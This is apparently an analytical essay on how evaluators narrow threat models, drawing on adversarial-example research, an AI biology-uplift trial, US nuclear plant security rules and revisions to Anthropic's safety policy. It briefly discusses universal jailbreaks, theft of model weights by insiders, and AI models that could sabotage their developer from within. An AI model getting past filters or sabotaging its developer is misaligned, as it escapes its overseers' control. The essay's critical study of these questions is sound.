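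The makers knowingly excluded physical attacks, and AMD had published the exclusion. Leaving these attacks out saves them money, which gives them a motive, but there may also be a good engineering reason, since it is hard to protect a machine from someone who can take it apart. AMD still issued fixes in December 2025 for an attack that requires physical access, which it describes in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* as outside its threat model.

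Whether the makers of secure enclaves gerrymandered their threat model by excluding physical access depends on what their customers believed. Schneier argues that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Customers who trust the data centre to guard its machines lose little from the exclusion, but those who bought the protection so that they would not have to trust the data centre lose most of what they paid for.

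A research field can also settle on a narrow set of attack methods without any company choosing it. Researchers who defend image classifiers usually allow the attacker only small changes to an existing image. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found this rule in well over fifty papers. Limiting the attacker's options can only lower the measured damage or leave it unchanged.

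Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could see, and found no compelling example. Many papers describe an attacker subtly altering a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, though knocking the sign over is much easier. Someone pirating a boxing match can crop the picture to get the stream past a copyright filter, because viewers will put up with it. Spammers make their images from scratch, so there is no original to compare them with. The usual measures of how much an image has changed are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel counts as a large change, but hardly anyone will see the difference.

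This is an argument, not an experimental result, and Carlini and colleagues partly answer it. They accept that the small-change threat model is "highly limited", but value it for being precise. They add that a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, although passing does not show that it would withstand them. If so, failing the test is enough reason to reject a defence. Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers, which suggests that the two positions are compatible.

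The rule seems to have spread by habit. Researchers found early on, to their surprise, that tiny changes could fool a classifier, and later researchers kept to tiny changes when they began to write about security. Gilmer and colleagues don't accuse anyone of wanting an easy test. The oversight was avoidable, though, because other researchers had been studying spammers and malware authors under more realistic assumptions for years.

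A result can be unreliable for reasons unrelated to scope. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper claimed that its defence worked even against an attacker who knew everything about it. Seven of the defences relied on disrupting the gradients that standard attacks follow. Athalye and colleagues kept to the limits each paper had set, and still defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. In four cases, a classifier protected only by that defence got no images right under attack.

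Applying Gilmer's criticism would not have revealed these failures, because the threat models already included the attacks that succeeded. The researchers hadn't tried hard enough to break their own work.

### Effort and time

A determined attacker can keep working after a test would have ended. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with risky laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and set them five tasks that together modelled making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

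Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, so AI made no detectable difference on this measure. But the AI group had got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, about six days sooner. The trial lasted eight weeks, so anyone who would have finished in week nine counted as a failure, and nobody knows how many such people there were in either group.

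A time limit can greatly lower the measured success rate. Suppose 5 per cent of beginners succeed within eight weeks, and those who fail keep trying with the same chance of success in each further eight weeks. After a year, 28 per cent (1 − 0.95^6.5) will have succeeded. The number of people trying has a similar effect. If ten beginners work separately for eight weeks, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). The real figures could be lower, because some people would never succeed, or higher, because others would learn from their mistakes.

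The participants in the trial worked alone and could not ask anyone for help or study at home, which probably lowered the success rate. But the researchers raised it by supplying an equipped laboratory and materials, and by using AI models with their safety filters turned off. Simplifying a test can therefore make the danger look larger as well as smaller.

The trial was also too small for the success rates it produced. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The uncertainty range includes anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. After the trial, they combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which put the likely benefit for a typical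 task at about 1.4 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial also did not test experts or later AI models. No participant had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and Hong and colleagues suggest that trained biologists can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. The researchers warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

Nothing here suggests bias. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers knew about the limits described here, and the paper lists most of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design. The limits will do harm only if someone takes the finding that beginners did no better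 in eight weeks with the AI of mid-2025 to mean that AI does not help people make viruses.

### Languages and populations

In Gaikwad's experiment, described earlier, a small AI model gave no unsafe answers in English but some in every other language tested, and the rate varied with the type of request. Fifty of the 75 requests were plain instructions, which produced unsafe answers in 4.4 per cent of attempts in the other languages. The remaining 25 came with supporting text, and their rate was 19.2 per cent. An evaluator who tested only plain instructions, even in all six languages, would have missed most of the unsafe answers.

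Finding no failures in 75 English requests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 4 per cent, by the rule of three. Gaikwad had started with 100 requests but dropped 25 about copyright, because the model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write Yoruba well enough to do the same. The reason is sensible and Gaikwad states it openly, but dropping these requests removed cases where the model had failed in English. Machine translation and machine grading may have produced some false alarms, but Gaikwad argues that requests written by native speakers, with slang and local references, would have exposed more failures.

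This looks like a blind spot, since the people who write the tests work in English and, according to Gaikwad, think first of American and British law. Complaints from users might eventually reveal what the tests missed, but the public databases of AI incidents rely largely on news in English, so they have much the same gap.

Medicine has a longer record of such mistakes. Gaikwad recalls that from 1977 to 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials in order to protect them. The trials may have been sound for the people in them, but as a result of the exclusion, doctors in those years prescribed drugs to women based on doses and side effects that researchers had studied mainly in men.

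Pulse oximeters, which clip on to a finger and estimate the oxygen in the blood, show how an oversight can become gerrymandering. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device reported as normal. Other researchers had documented the effect by 2005, but this did not lead to a fix. Before that earlier evidence appeared, a manufacturer could perhaps say that nobody had thought of the problem. Afterwards, there was good reason to think the omission was serious, and anyone who still described the devices as accurate for patients in general met all the conditions for gerrymandering, whatever their motive.

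### Stage of the system's life

A test done at one moment may not cover what happens before or after it. Anderson criticised a European scheme for certifying security products because it assumed that customers would install and run them with essentially no errors. The banks' troubles mostly began during installation and use. One bank borrowed a contractor's laptop to set up a secret key. The contractor kept a copy and later used it to obtain the key from which the bank calculated its customers' PINs, though he stole nothing. The certified equipment may have met its specification throughout.

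Some banks never installed the equipment. At least 1,000 American banks processed their own card transactions, but salesmen told Anderson that only 300 of these processing centres had bought the special devices for protecting keys by late 1990. Salesmen's recollections are a rough source, but if the figure is about right, testing the device had no bearing on the security of most centres. Anderson compares the certifiers to an inspector who approves a Boeing 747 for teaching beginners to fly. He wanted certification to cover installation, training and maintenance.

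The designers had overestimated their customers' skill, but Anderson also thought that vendors would rather flatter a customer and close the sale than tell him he needed help.

With AI systems, the neglected stage may be the one before release. A developer's staff can use a new model for months before the public does, including to write code or run experiments on the company's systems. If staff use it for four months and the public then uses it for eight, a threat model that begins on release day leaves out a third of the time the model is in use. It also leaves out any misuse by employees or theft of the model before release, and any harm the model causes by itself during training or testing. Filters that block dangerous requests from the public don't help if staff use a version without them. The risk estimate for the eight public months could be accurate even if the most dangerous period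 came before them.

### The baseline for comparison

Evaluators often want to know the marginal risk, which is the risk that a system adds to what would exist without it, so they have to choose what to compare the system with. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the comparison group used the internet with every known AI tool blocked, including the summaries that search engines now generate. Any benefit from the newer models would probably have looked smaller if that group had used an older chatbot. It would probably have looked larger if the group had used only a library, since people in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

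A strong baseline also limits how large a benefit anyone can measure. In the internet group, 55.3 per cent succeeded in growing cells, far more than the researchers expected. Even if everyone with AI had succeeded, their success rate would have been only about 1.8 times as high. It was 68.8 per cent, or 1.25 times as high, and the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

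The choice of baseline matters most when the baseline changes over time. Suppose each new AI model makes a crime 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the previous model did, and the developer compares each model only with the one before it. Every report will show an increase of 30 per cent, which may be too small to require action. After five models, the crime is 1.3^5, or about 3.7, times as likely to succeed as it was at the start, but none of the reports includes that total increase.

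Comparing a model with its predecessor is appropriate for some decisions. If criminals already have last year's model and nobody can take it back, a developer deciding whether to release this year's should ask how much risk it would add. But a government can't use that comparison to measure how much AI as a whole has increased the risk.

Two evaluators who agree on the baseline can also get very different answers if they measure success differently. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) again compared beginners using AI with beginners using only the internet, but on questions and coding problems they could do on a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. On long written answers about virology, however, the people with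 AI scored slightly lower (0.534 against 0.582).

An advocate of lighter safeguards could cite the laboratory trial to show that AI makes no difference, while an opponent could cite the computer study to show that it quadruples the odds. Both results are real, and both come from comparisons with the internet alone. Neither paper shows signs of bias, and each states the kind of task it tested, the computer study in its title and the laboratory trial in its abstract. Hong and colleagues think that part of the gap comes from the physical skills of laboratory work, which are hard to convey in writing, and part from beginners not knowing how to use the models well, which practice could fix even if the AI did not improve.

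## What happened when the US nuclear regulator chose the attackers that plants must resist?

Outsiders rarely see the drafts of a threat model, so they can't tell whether its writers removed a threat or never thought of it. An exception is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) revision of its security requirements after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Auditors later compared the drafts and could see which threats the agency's analysts had included and when those threats were removed. Most of the public evidence comes from *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

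### The design basis threat

In 2006 the United States had 103 commercial nuclear plants at 65 sites. Private guards defend them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the owners a description of the attack those guards must be able to stop, called the design basis threat. It covers the number of attackers, their training, weapons and tactics, the size of any vehicle bomb, and help from an insider. The NRC keeps the details secret because they could help someone plan an attack. The public version mentions only several well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons and a knowledgeable insider.

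The design basis threat has always been less severe than the worst attack anyone could mount. The NRC wrote the first version in the late 1970s and added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. Regulations dating from 1967 also excuse plants from defending themselves against an "enemy of the United States", a provision meant to cover a possible Cuban attack on a reactor in Florida.

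The NRC tests a plant's guards through force-on-force inspections, which usually consist of three mock attacks over three days. A professional team tries to reach equipment whose destruction would release radioactive material. The team may use only the numbers, weapons, explosives and tactics in the design basis threat, so a plant that wins has shown that it can stop the attack the NRC described. Shortly before the audit ended, the commissioners approved mock attacks that exceed that threat, but only at plants that volunteer and have clearly won their first two mock attacks.

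At one site, GAO's auditors saw guards fit their defense to the number of attackers in the design basis threat. After mock attackers broke through the perimeter, guards in bullet-resistant posts covered the gap. Once the guards had accounted for that number of attackers, they left those posts for positions inside. This left the gap uncovered, even though a real group might have included another attacker. Some or all of the attackers got past the perimeter in all three exercises, and they may have reached their targets in two. The owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the site passed a second inspection.

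### The revision of April 2003

The NRC's threat analysts work from intelligence that other agencies supply. For each weapon or tactic, they asked which groups had used it, how often, against what sort of target, whether in a stable country or a civil war, and how easily someone could obtain it. They chose a number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a higher number, but thought the authorities would be more likely to detect a larger group before it could strike. They also reasoned that several cells would not necessarily attack the same plant.

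In January 2003 the NRC's analysts sent a draft to plant owners, the industry's association (the Nuclear Energy Institute), other federal agencies and the affected states. The NRC asked the industry what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop, and at what cost. The analysts kept studying the intelligence while comments came in, and sent their recommendations to the commissioners in April.

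| Part of the threat | Industry's objection to the draft | Analysts' recommendation in April | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None reported | More than before | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Improbable, and some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | Larger than before, but cut from the draft to the size the industry proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | Too costly, or the government's job to repel | Longer list than before, but without several weapons from the draft | Two more weapons removed |
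| Violent insider | No cost-effective defence | Kept | Kept, but staff screening may count as reducing the likelihood |
| Weight each attacker carries | None reported | Based on how far attackers would rely on speed | Reduced |

The institute estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million initially, then up to $2 million a year. The total for all 65 sites would be $65 million to $455 million, plus up to $130 million a year. The institute wrote that another weapon would make the plants' existing ballistic shielding obsolete. It estimated that guarding against a violent insider would cost $5 million per site per year for extra staff alone, or $325 million a year across the industry. It also reported that owners had spent more than $1.2 billion on security since September 2001. All these figures come from the industry, which would have had to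 pay, but they were large enough to give owners a strong reason to object.

The analysts kept the violent insider and one weapon that the industry wanted removed, which they said had been a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s. They said they had dropped other weapons because terrorists seldom used them in assaults, even though some were widely available and violent criminals in the United States did use them. They explained the smaller vehicle bomb partly by saying that terrorists had rarely used one as large as the draft's. They also said that including the larger bomb would not be reasonable or practical, which is a reason about the plants rather than about terrorists.

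Four commissioners were then in office, and any change needed three votes. They accepted most of the recommendations but removed two weapons that the analysts had concluded someone could plausibly use against an American plant, including the one that had been a staple since the 1970s. The evidence for both was fairly strong. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, though nobody had used it in an attack there. The other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos.

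The memorandum recording the decision gave no reason for removing the two weapons, but the commissioners gave several in their individual notes. One commissioner thought the weapons were characteristic of an enemy of the United States, and therefore the government's responsibility. Another agreed that the danger had grown, but wanted the staff to find out first whether private guards could reasonably face such weapons. A third wanted both weapons included, partly because he thought the defence against one of them was affordable.

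GAO did not publicly name the weapons. Danielle Brian, who led the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, identified them to Congress as rocket-propelled grenades and .50-calibre rifles with armour-piercing rounds. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian* gives the vote as three to one. Brian was campaigning for stricter rules, and her account is not always accurate. For instance, she blamed the commissioners for shrinking the truck bomb, but the analysts had done so before the vote.

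### What the auditors did and found

GAO investigated from November 2004 to January 2006. Its staff compared the old design basis threat with the January draft, the April recommendations and the version the commissioners approved. They also compared the changes with the industry's written comments, and read three of the analysts' threat reports and the commissioners' voting record. They interviewed the head of the threat analysts, three of the four commissioners who had voted, and officials from the FBI and the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy. To see what plants had done in response, they visited four sites, one in each NRC region, and watched three mock attack inspections at two others. GAO acknowledged that four sites are too few to represent the whole industry, but the evidence about the drafts doesn't depend on the visits.

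The auditors called the process generally logical and well defined, and the new standard required plants to defend against more attackers, more weapons and a bigger bomb than the old one. But they found that the way the NRC gathered comments made it appear that the agency had based some changes on what the industry thought feasible to defend against, rather than on the threat. They also objected that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force could reasonably face.

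NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of how reasonable the defences would be, and that none was made solely because of the industry's views. They had collected comments during the analysis to finish sooner after the 2001 attacks, and had since returned to doing one after the other. They also denied that the commissioners had acted arbitrarily.

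GAO noted that the analysts had made changes the industry recommended even though the intelligence had not changed. The officials could still be right, because people can study the same reports for longer and honestly reach a different view. The analysts also turned down some of the industry's requests, which counts in the officials' favour. But every change to the draft that GAO describes made the threat smaller, and the bomb ended up at exactly the size the industry had proposed. Either further analysis or pressure could have produced that result, and the drafts don't show which did. This is presumably why GAO reported an appearance of influence but didn't allege actual influence.

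The Department of Energy also runs sites where sabotage could release radioactive material. Its officials said they had used similar intelligence to set the number of attackers, but its design basis threat for those sites included several weapons that the NRC's did not. The NRC's analysts had recommended some of the dropped weapons for different facilities, which held material that could be used to make a nuclear bomb. The NRC considered that thieves would need greater capabilities, since they would have to get out as well as in, and that the consequences could be much worse. Brian answered that the worst attack on a weapons site would also be suicidal, with the attackers setting off a nuclear explosion on the spot.

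### Estimating the threat and deciding who pays

The officials were judging both whether terrorists might bring a certain weapon to a nuclear plant and whether the plant's owner should have to pay for guards who could stop them. The first question is a matter of evidence, but the second depends on cost, the law and what soldiers and police can do instead. Defending against a plausible weapon may therefore still be too much to require of a private company.

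GAO thought considering cost was a proper part of the commissioners' job. Someone has to consider it, because analysts who never pay for a defence have little reason to leave any threat out. But cost becomes a problem when it changes the estimate of the threat. If commissioners exclude a weapon because of cost but record that terrorists rarely use it, nobody has a reason to prepare for it. Recording instead that the weapon is plausible but too expensive for plant guards to defend against would let anyone who reads the record see that a danger remains and ask the police or the army to deal with it.

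One commissioner wanted to retain the larger vehicle bomb among the threats that plants must resist, and to exempt sites that didn't have enough land to keep such a bomb at a safe distance. The exempted plants would have been no safer than under the majority's decision, but the regulator would have had a list of them.

Brian wanted security professionals to determine the threat first. If private guards could not defend against it, she argued, the government should step in at the industry's expense. She also doubted that outside help would arrive in time. She testified that the Department of Energy estimated a police assault team would need an hour and a half to two hours to assemble, travel and engage, whereas attackers would win or lose within three to eight minutes. If she was right, making the government responsible for a threat leaves the plant exposed to it unless the government stations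 people nearby.

Removing the two weapons meets the first two conditions for gerrymandering, because the commissioners left out a pathway that their own analysts had given them reason to take seriously. The third condition, a conclusion broader than the scope, is harder to judge. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (Holt and Andrews, 2008), a report for Congress, quotes the NRC as calling the new standard the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to face under existing law. A careful reader would gather that larger threats existed. But someone who heard that a nearby plant had passed its mock attack could not have learned that the attackers had lacked two plausible weapons, because that information was secret.

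### The recommendations and the 2007 rule

The auditors recommended that a separate office, not the threat analysts, collect the industry's views, that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what to exclude, and that the NRC keep making its mock attacks more realistic. In a letter to Congress that June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2006) accepted the first and third recommendations. Another branch would now receive comments, and the analysts would give senior managers their initial assessment before any feedback reached them. The chairman, Nils Diaz, rejected the second because detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgment.

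GAO's follow-up page nevertheless lists all three recommendations as "Closed - Implemented". For the recommendation on criteria, it cites a March 2007 rule in which the NRC explained that the exemption for enemies of the United States was aimed at attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. This answers part of the recommendation. The other changes on the page are additions to the threat, such as cyber attacks. The auditors had also asked for factors for deciding what private guards can reasonably face, and for weights for those factors, but the page mentions neither. On this evidence, "partly implemented" would have been more accurate.

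In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress ordered the NRC to revise the design basis threat by a public rule and to consider twelve factors. They included the events of 11 September, suicide attacks, several coordinated teams with many people, large explosive devices and modern weapons, attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant operates, and attacks on shipments of spent fuel. The NRC did not have to add all of these factors to the threat. In the final rule, it assumed that attackers might form more than one team, enter from several points, arrive by water, and combine a vehicle bomb with another assault.

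The NRC left out attacks by aircraft, although the attacks of September 11, 2001 had prompted the revision and al-Qaeda's original plan for that day had included nuclear plants among the possible targets. The NRC also rejected a petition from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, to surround reactors with barriers of steel beams and cables. As Holt and Andrews report, the NRC argued that plants already had to limit the damage from a crash, and that actively stopping a plane was the job of other federal bodies, including the military. Diaz had written earlier that, according to the agency's studies, a crash was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to endanger the public. Critics replied that after 2001 nobody could call such an attack far-fetched.

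The NRC publicly named this threat, gave its reason for excluding it and said who was responsible for stopping it, so people who disagree can challenge the decision. It did none of this publicly for the two weapons. In October 2007 the NRC also proposed requiring designers of new reactors to account for the impact of a large airliner. The proposal did not apply to existing plants. The manufacturer Westinghouse had already offered to line the containment building of its AP1000 reactor with steel.

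### The state of the rule in 2026

The NRC is now loosening several of these requirements. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to revise its regulations wholesale and to make reactor security rules less burdensome and "responsive to credible risks". That December the NRC proposed an expiry date for its aircraft assessment rule. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* lists the rule among several that the agency regards as obsolete.

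In April 2026, the commissioners voted to phase out mock attacks led by the NRC by 2028, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). After that, each plant will run its own exercise while the NRC observes. The agency's staff had recommended a milder change, with two exercises and an option for plants to help write the scenarios.

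Conflicts of interest in these exercises have been a concern since at least 2004, when GAO criticised the industry for choosing Wackenhut, which guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, to supply the mock attackers as well. The 2005 Act then required the NRC to mitigate such conflicts. In Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, a Turkish news report, Edward Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compares the new arrangement to professional wrestling. The NRC responds that conflicts of interest will matter much less because the exercises will become training instead of a pass-or-fail test. That may be true, but a training exercise also gives the public less evidence that a plant could stop an attack.

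In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a broader rewrite of its security rules, which would replace many detailed requirements with general performance standards. In the press release *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh argues that the old rules reflect past threats and technologies. The official notice, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount rate, with almost all of the money going to the industry. Its executive summary promises continued protection against "credible threats" but does not quantify any change in the risk of a successful attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the aim is simply to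 save owners money.

The public could comment on the proposal until 27 July. If the NRC adopts it, its effects will depend largely on who decides which threats are credible, and whether they know the cost of the defence when they decide.

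## Have AI developers narrowed their threat models to reach a reassuring answer?

AI developers have several times removed a threat from their safety policies, sometimes within days of launching a model. It is much harder to tell whether they did so to get a reassuring answer. Auditors of the nuclear regulator could read its drafts, but outsiders can only compare the policies an AI developer publishes and the reasons it gives for changing them.

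### How the policies work

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which severe risks it assesses, what thresholds it uses and what safeguards it applies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework.

These policies rely on capability thresholds. One threshold might be that a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model for this capability. If the developer can't rule it out, it adds filters that block dangerous answers and strengthens its defences against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filters.

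A developer can narrow the threat model in such a policy by dropping a category of risk, raising a threshold so that fewer models reach it, or no longer requiring safeguards to stop certain attackers. The developer also writes the policy, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up to oversee it.

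Changes in definitions can matter as much as changes in thresholds. Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation and gave thousands of deaths as an example. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead gave existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. An attack that killed 5,000 people would have been large enough for the first definition but might not be for the second. However, the 2023 definition also required that an AI model directly cause the damage and that the damage would not have happened without it. The 2026 definition drops this requirement, so it also covers disasters to which AI only contributed. It is therefore narrower about the size of the harm but wider about its cause.

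Most of the detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, partly because it keeps old versions online and publishes marked-up copies of most revisions (Anthropic, 2026). Narrowing would be harder to detect at a developer that disclosed less, so the number of known changes is a poor guide to which company narrows its threat models most.

### Employees who can reach the weights

In spring 2025 Anthropic was preparing to use its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time. To meet the security requirements, the company had to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal model weights. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 31 March, listed criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees among those attackers. Anthropic promised to reduce "most insider risk", with one exception,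 in a footnote, for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the footnote on 14 May. Employees stayed on the list of attackers, but the company promised robust controls only against "basic" insider risk. It put all sophisticated insiders out of scope, as well as insiders working for a state. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, and a basic insider as someone without such access.

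This definition of "sophisticated" depends entirely on access, although the word normally describes skill. An engineer who could copy the weights with a few commands counts as sophisticated even if he knows nothing about hacking, while a gifted hacker in the accounts department counts as basic. It would be much like the hotel manager promising that the safes were secure against all staff except those who had the master code. The definitions also overlap, because an employee who doesn't have access but could request it fits both.

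Anthropic did not disclose how many people it had excluded, or explain which systems count as processing model weights. The risk of theft depends on how many people were excluded. Suppose one employee in a thousand would steal the weights in a given year if he could (the rate is invented). The chance that at least one person in the excluded group would steal them that year is about 5 per cent if the group contains 50 people, and about 39 per cent if it contains 500.

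Excluding these employees may also weaken the promise about outsiders. Organised criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, and if that employee has access to the weights, the criminals can do whatever the employee can. If the promise covers this kind of attack, Anthropic needs controls on privileged accounts, and many of those controls would also stop a dishonest employee. Otherwise, the promise of protection against cybercrime groups covers much less than it appears to.

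Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May, when it launched Claude Opus 4, eight days after changing the footnote. It called the footnote change a minor revision and gave its reasons in a changelog, which it has kept in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its first reason, which concerned weapons, was that the danger arises when large numbers of people can use a model without safeguards. Anthropic argued that a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the filters, is more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights, so they hardly affect the risk.

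If jailbreaks are much more likely than theft, excluding these employees leaves out only a small part of the risk, but Anthropic didn't publish an estimate of either likelihood. The small number of employees is a weaker argument. It makes theft less likely, but a single thief could give copies to any number of people. Anthropic can also fix its filters after a jailbreak, but it could not recall weights that someone had posted online.

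The second reason concerned models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic thought the main danger was that they would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal them. This leaves out the danger of a rival company or a government stealing the model and using it to speed up its own AI research, perhaps with fewer precautions. ASL-3 security also had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, at which AI would dramatically accelerate AI progress. The weights of a model just below that threshold could be extremely valuable, even if those of a model that only matches a junior researcher are barely worth stealing.

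Critics of the change accepted that the new standard might be defensible for the weapons threshold, that the extra danger from Opus 4 was probably modest, and that other developers had promised less. They also gave Anthropic credit for publishing its changes. Their main worry was that Anthropic might have lowered the standard because the company was about to fail it.

The public record doesn't settle this. Anthropic described the activation as a precaution because it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. But its own policy requires it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is safely below it. If its permanent security had fallen short of the old footnote, Anthropic could still have complied with interim measures that gave the same assurance. It may also have met the old standard and rewritten the footnote because nobody can audit a promise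 to reduce "most" insider risk. An outsider would need to know what security was in place on 13 May and who proposed the change to tell these explanations apart.

Anthropic also had some defences against the pathway excluded from the standard. In October 2024 it planned to remove permanent high-level access to the weights and to simulate attacks by insiders. When it activated ASL-3, it reported that two people had to authorise access to the weights, and that it was limiting how fast data could leave its secure systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy something as large as a model. It said it still had to improve its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

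A later dispute shows how unclear the boundary was. Claude runs partly in other companies' data centres, and some of those companies compete with Anthropic. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on a forum for discussing AI risk, argues that the model's weights can be no more secure than those companies are. Anthropic's threat model included corporate espionage teams, so the post concludes that Anthropic had promised to resist spies at its own suppliers and probably couldn't. The argument fails if suppliers' staff count as sophisticated insiders, whom the threat model excluded. But then the exclusion covers many people who don't work for Anthropic, and Anthropic had justified it by the small number of *employees* who could steal a model.

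Anthropic evidently does think that privileged insiders become dangerous at some point. In its 2026 policy, it recommends that once AI can automate research on a large scale, developers should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. The controls it recommends would also restrain the chief executive. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic has not committed to following it on its own.

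### Novel chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's policy has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons and for novel ones. Anthropic already gives its strongest models the protections required by the threshold for known weapons. On 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of the policy, it rewrote the threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover models that significantly help people make and use such weapons and now covers models that can take the place of a rare expert. The four footnotes it added to define the terms matter as much as the main text.

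| Part of the threshold | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of help | Significant help | Replacing scarce human expertise | Narrower |
| Whose expertise | Not specified | That of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Narrower |
| Stages of the work | Creating or obtaining the weapon, and deploying it | Everything from design to dissemination, as relevant | Narrower |
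| Who gets the help | Any threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with experts | A team with, say, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Mixed |
| Size of the harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse | Wider |
| Baseline | Not specified | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Wider or unchanged |

The change in who gets the help has mixed effects. Naming a well-funded team makes the threshold easier to reach, because a model good enough to make a poor team succeed is also good enough for a rich one. But the threshold no longer covers a team that already employs a world-leading specialist, because the model has nobody to replace. The fixed 2023 baseline is an improvement because it prevents the drift that occurs when a developer compares each model only with the previous one.

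Four imaginary models show what the two main changes do together. In each case the model helps a team to make a novel weapon:

| What the model does | How bad the weapon is | Crosses old threshold? | Crosses new threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the time that a leading specialist needs | Far worse than COVID-19 | Yes | No |
| Replaces the specialist at every stage | Far worse than COVID-19 | Yes | Yes |
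| Halves the time that a leading specialist needs | About as bad as COVID-19 | No | No |
| Replaces the specialist at every stage | About as bad as COVID-19 | No | Yes |

The last row disproves some critics' claim that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross. They seem to have overlooked the footnote about COVID-19, but they had good reason to worry about the first row. A model will probably be able to speed up an expert's work well before it can do that work without the expert, so developers are likely to encounter that case first.

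The new wording also depends on the assumption that scarce expertise is the main barrier to developing such weapons. If teams more often fail for lack of materials, money or laboratory skill, a model could remove those obstacles without crossing the threshold. Even if expertise is the main barrier, a large team of good but not outstanding scientists might get past it with a lot of help from a model. That help would have counted under the old wording if it was significant, but it counts under the new wording only if the model does what would otherwise have required a leading specialist.

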